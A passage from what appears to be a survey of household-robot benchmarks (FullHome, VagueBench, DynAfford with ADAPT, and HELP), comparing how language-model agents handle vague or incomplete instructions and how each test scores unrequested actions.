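The fixed rules may also suit FullHome unusually well, because its process tasks draw on the same routines, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it and closing an appliance before starting it. Li and colleagues wrote the rules before the test, and the rules do not use its answers, but they would probably help less in a home with other routines.

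They also did not give a model the correct task outright, as Wan and colleagues did with the true subgoal in HandMeThat. In the closest condition, models received exactly the relevant part of the scene. The models did better than with TaskGround but still failed some tasks, which suggests that models misread what people want even when the scene contains nothing irrelevant.

### Taking the place and the tool out of a clear instruction

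FullHome's requests omit conditions that the robot has to supply. Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *VAGUEBENCH*, studied details that a robot should be able to do without. They took detailed household instructions from ALFRED, an older set of tasks in a simulated 3D home, and wrote a shorter version of each. They kept a pair only if all three reviewers agreed that the two versions meant the same thing and that the shorter one was still clear, which left 1,303 pairs.

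The table shows five of the nine kinds of detail they removed, with success rates on the full and short versions:

| Detail removed | Full wording | Short wording | Success, full | Success, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where an object is | "take the cup from the fridge" | "take the cup" | 61.9% | 47.7% |
| Which appliance to use | "heat up the bread with the microwave" | "heat the bread" | 36.8% | 14.7% |
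| The exact surface | "place the cup on the counter next to the microwave" | "place the cup next to the microwave" | 39.5% | 21.0% |
| The tool | "pick up the knife, cut the bread" | "cut the bread" | 39.1% | 23.9% |
| Where something was before | "put the cup back into the fridge" | "put the cup back" | 40.0% | 15.0% |

These figures are probably for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, since the drops are much larger than the average across all agents. Some categories are small. The figures in the last row are consistent with a sample of only 20 tasks, with successes falling from eight to three.

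Qu and colleagues tested four models that accept images and two ways of organising an agent's work. On average, success fell from 39.7% with full instructions to 31.8% with short ones, a drop of about a fifth. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 43.5% to 28.4%, and GPT-4o from 49.1% to 39.5%. GPT-4o returned an empty plan for 18.9% of the short instructions, compared with 10.3% of the full ones. Performance fell by about 12% when one kind of detail was missing and by 40% when four or more were.

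Of the three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL compared, the largest lost the biggest share of its successes on the short instructions. The 3-billion-parameter model lost hardly any, but it succeeded in only 1.9% of tasks to begin with. The largest model was still the best at the short instructions, succeeding in 28.4% of tasks against 23.3% for the middle one.

### The cabbage and the tomato

Given "Wash the cabbage in the sink, put the cabbage on the counter", the agent completed the task correctly. Without "in the sink", it tried to use the faucet instead. A person would probably go to the faucet too, so the error looks more like a gap in the agent's knowledge of the simulator, which requires the sink, than a misunderstanding of the request.

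In the other case, the instruction to cook a tomato in the microwave and put it on the counter by the sink became "Cook the tomato and place it by the sink." The agent cooked the tomato but put it in the wrong spot. However, the shorter wording allows more spots than the original. Qu and colleagues write that removing such constraints enlarges the set of acceptable solutions, which doesn't fit well with their claim that the meaning stays the same. If the scoring still follows the original instruction, an agent can fail after following the short version exactly. Qu and colleagues don't report how many failures were of this kind.

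A test on a real robot arm raises the same doubt. The arm moved two earphones from a red and a blue cube to the table in five of ten trials, but succeeded only once when the instruction was "put the earphones on the table". In a larger test with 27 pairs of instructions, each tried five times, success fell from 77.8% to 45.9%, a drop too large to be chance. The baseline was high, though, because the real tasks were simpler than the simulated ones.

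### An instruction not to infer

A prompt that tells the agent to guess less restored part of the lost performance. Qu and colleagues added three rules for reading an instruction:

- Concentrate on the target object and the state it should end up in.
- Don't infer attributes or constraints that the instruction doesn't state.
- Ignore extra details unless the task needs them.

With this prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's relative drop in success from full to short instructions shrank from 34.7% to 11.3%, but its success on full instructions also fell, from 43.5% to 40.0%. If the 11.3% is relative to this lower figure, success on short instructions rose from 28.4% to about 35.5%. That gain is about twice the loss on full instructions, so the prompt would raise overall success if more than a third of the requests are short.

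This isn't clear evidence against inferring intent, because the first rule requires the agent to identify the goal before it acts, much like TaskGround's second step. Qu and colleagues didn't test the three rules separately, so the gain could come from stating the goal, from not adding assumptions, or from both.

The second rule would also do harm in FullHome, where a robot that infers nothing beyond the words of the request leaves the grandmother's window open. The rule suits VagueBench because the reviewers made sure that no missing detail was needed. A robot at home would have to tell whether a missing detail matters, and neither test measures that.

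### Objects that turn out to be unusable

A request can also be clear when the person makes it, but the robot may then find that the object isn't ready to use. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with DynAfford, a version of ALFRED in which a microwave may be in use, a pan may already have been used, or a cloth may be dirty. The instruction doesn't mention these conditions. An agent told to put a cloth in the drawer passes only if the cloth it puts there is clean.

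Their add-on, also called ADAPT, checks an object just before the agent uses it. A small model that accepts images compares the agent's current view with one picture of a usable object of that kind and one of an unusable one. If the object looks unusable, a language model chooses a remedy, such as waiting or cleaning, and the agent then returns to its original plan. In one task, an agent without ADAPT found the microwave occupied, lost track of its plan and turned back and forth until it failed after 797 steps. With ADAPT, it waited and finished in 206 steps.

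Chen and colleagues added the module to two existing agents, FILM and CAPEAM. These are success rates in percent, for rooms that appeared in the training data and for new ones:

| Test tasks | FILM | FILM with ADAPT | CAPEAM | CAPEAM with ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar rooms, every object usable | 13.6 | 10.7 | 37.9 | 38.3 |
| Familiar rooms, something unusable | 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
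| New rooms, every object usable | 16.7 | 21.5 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| New rooms, something unusable | 1.8 | 10.8 | 1.4 | 3.7 |

With ADAPT, FILM's success rate in new rooms rose from 9.3% to 16.2% across both kinds of task, a relative improvement of 73%. That is about 68 more successes in 995 tasks, and roughly 24 of them came from tasks in which every object was usable. Noticing unusable objects can't directly explain those 24. In familiar rooms, FILM with ADAPT had about six fewer successes in 214 tasks where every object was usable.

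Even with ADAPT, both agents failed almost 90% or more of the tasks with an unusable object. Much of the difficulty is in recognizing that the object is unusable. The image model was correct about 75% of the time overall, though it reached 96% for microwaves. In a smaller comparison, apparently on about 65 tasks, CAPEAM succeeded in 6% of tasks alone, 28% with ADAPT and 46% with a hand-written rule that had access to the simulator's true object states. Even with the true states, more than half the tasks failed for other reasons.

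ADAPT can also find a problem that isn't there. In one task, the agent had to cook a potato and the microwave was usable. Without ADAPT, CAPEAM completed the task. With ADAPT, the agent saw only half of the microwave, mistook a nearby dishwasher for it, judged the dishwasher unavailable and waited. It then tried to open the dishwasher, and the task failed.

### Splitting a vague instruction into clear ones

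The request "Pick up the clothes from the floor and place them in the drawer" doesn't specify how many things the robot should pick up. In *HELP* (Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues, 2025), a language model first chooses what to look up, here "clothes", and image software lists the clothes it detects. A planner then writes a plain instruction for each item, such as "Pick up the shirt", and a second planner turns each instruction into actions. The system uses models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

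Korchemnyi and colleagues tested HELP on ALFRED, counting a plan as correct only if every action and object matched the reference. With the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna, HELP matched 64% of 812 plans, compared with 15% and 12% for two earlier methods. Without a step that replaces object names with the closest names in the simulator, HELP matched 35%, so much of its score depends on using the simulator's vocabulary. On a real robot, it completed 12 of 15 tasks.

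Splitting the work also helped with long plans. GPT-4.1, writing whole plans at once, got only 39% of the 16-step plans exactly right, partly because it invented object names. HELP's accuracy fell only slightly as plans grew. The tests had no separate score for instructions like the one about the clothes, so they show that splitting makes planning easier, but not how well it resolves ambiguity.

The method also works only if the person wants everything in the category moved. One example in its prompt is an instruction to put all the objects from the floor into the box. If the image software finds a doormat and the dog's bowl, the planner will write an instruction to move each, though a person would leave them where they are.

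### Doing more than the person asked

An agent that fills in missing details can also add steps that nobody wants. Korchemnyi and colleagues found that planners told only to pick something up often also put it down somewhere. They suspect that the worked examples caused this, since so many household tasks end that way. The extra step would be a mistake if, for example, someone asked a robot to hold the lamp while she changed the bulb.

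Whether such a mistake affects the score depends on the test:

| Test | What counts as success | What an unnecessary but possible action costs |
|---|---|---|
| FullHome | Every required condition holds at the end, in the right order for process tasks | Nothing, unless it undoes a condition or breaks the order |
| VagueBench | The agent completes the task | Nothing directly; a separate measure counts only invalid actions |
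| DynAfford | The goal holds at the end, including unstated cleaning | Nothing in the success rate; a second score falls as the route gets longer |
| HELP's exact match | The plan is identical to the reference | The whole plan fails |

FullHome is the most lenient. Its prompts tell the model to "be inclusive" when choosing objects and to include all the goals that the request and the household context imply, which is good advice when extra work carries no penalty. Suppose a robot closes the grandmother's window, wipes the table, washes the cup and puts it on the table. It also washes two other cups, tidies her papers and closes the kitchen window. FullHome would count this as a full success, though she needed only the first four of the eight changes. Precision, which Tan and colleagues used to judge help in CLIPS, would be 50%.

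HELP's exact match metric has the opposite problem. A plan that wipes the table before putting a cup on it fails if the reference plan doesn't include wiping, even if the user would have welcomed it. A fairer score would compare the house before and after, and subtract points for each unrequested change according to how much trouble it causes. The penalty would be almost nothing for an extra clean cup, while it might be large for rearranged papers.

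### Other people's habits

Common sense describes what most households do, which may not be what a particular household does. In one FullHome task, a person says she is going to bed and wants the place calm and dark, with "no screens left glowing". The answer key requires the robot to turn off four lamps and lights, the television and the computer. That is a reasonable guess, but turning off the monitor would have been enough, and someone who backs up her photos overnight would be annoyed to find the computer off.

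DynAfford's dirty cloth is similar. Most people don't want dirty cloths in a drawer, but a family might keep its used cleaning rags in one until washing day. In that home, the literal reading is correct, and an agent that washes the rag first wastes its time. The agent can't tell which home it is in from the scene alone, because a dirty rag on the counter looks the same in both, but it could tell from a record of where the family put the last one. GPT-4 Turbo made the same sort of error in HandMeThat when it brought a radish to the person handling soup.

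None of these tests gives the agent any record of the household, and their designers chose what counts as normal. Li and colleagues also removed every request whose intent their reviewers found ambiguous, so the scene always contains the answer. AmbiK counts it as a mistake to ask about something common sense should settle. An agent can score well on such tests by always making the usual assumption, even if it can't recognise a home where that assumption is wrong.
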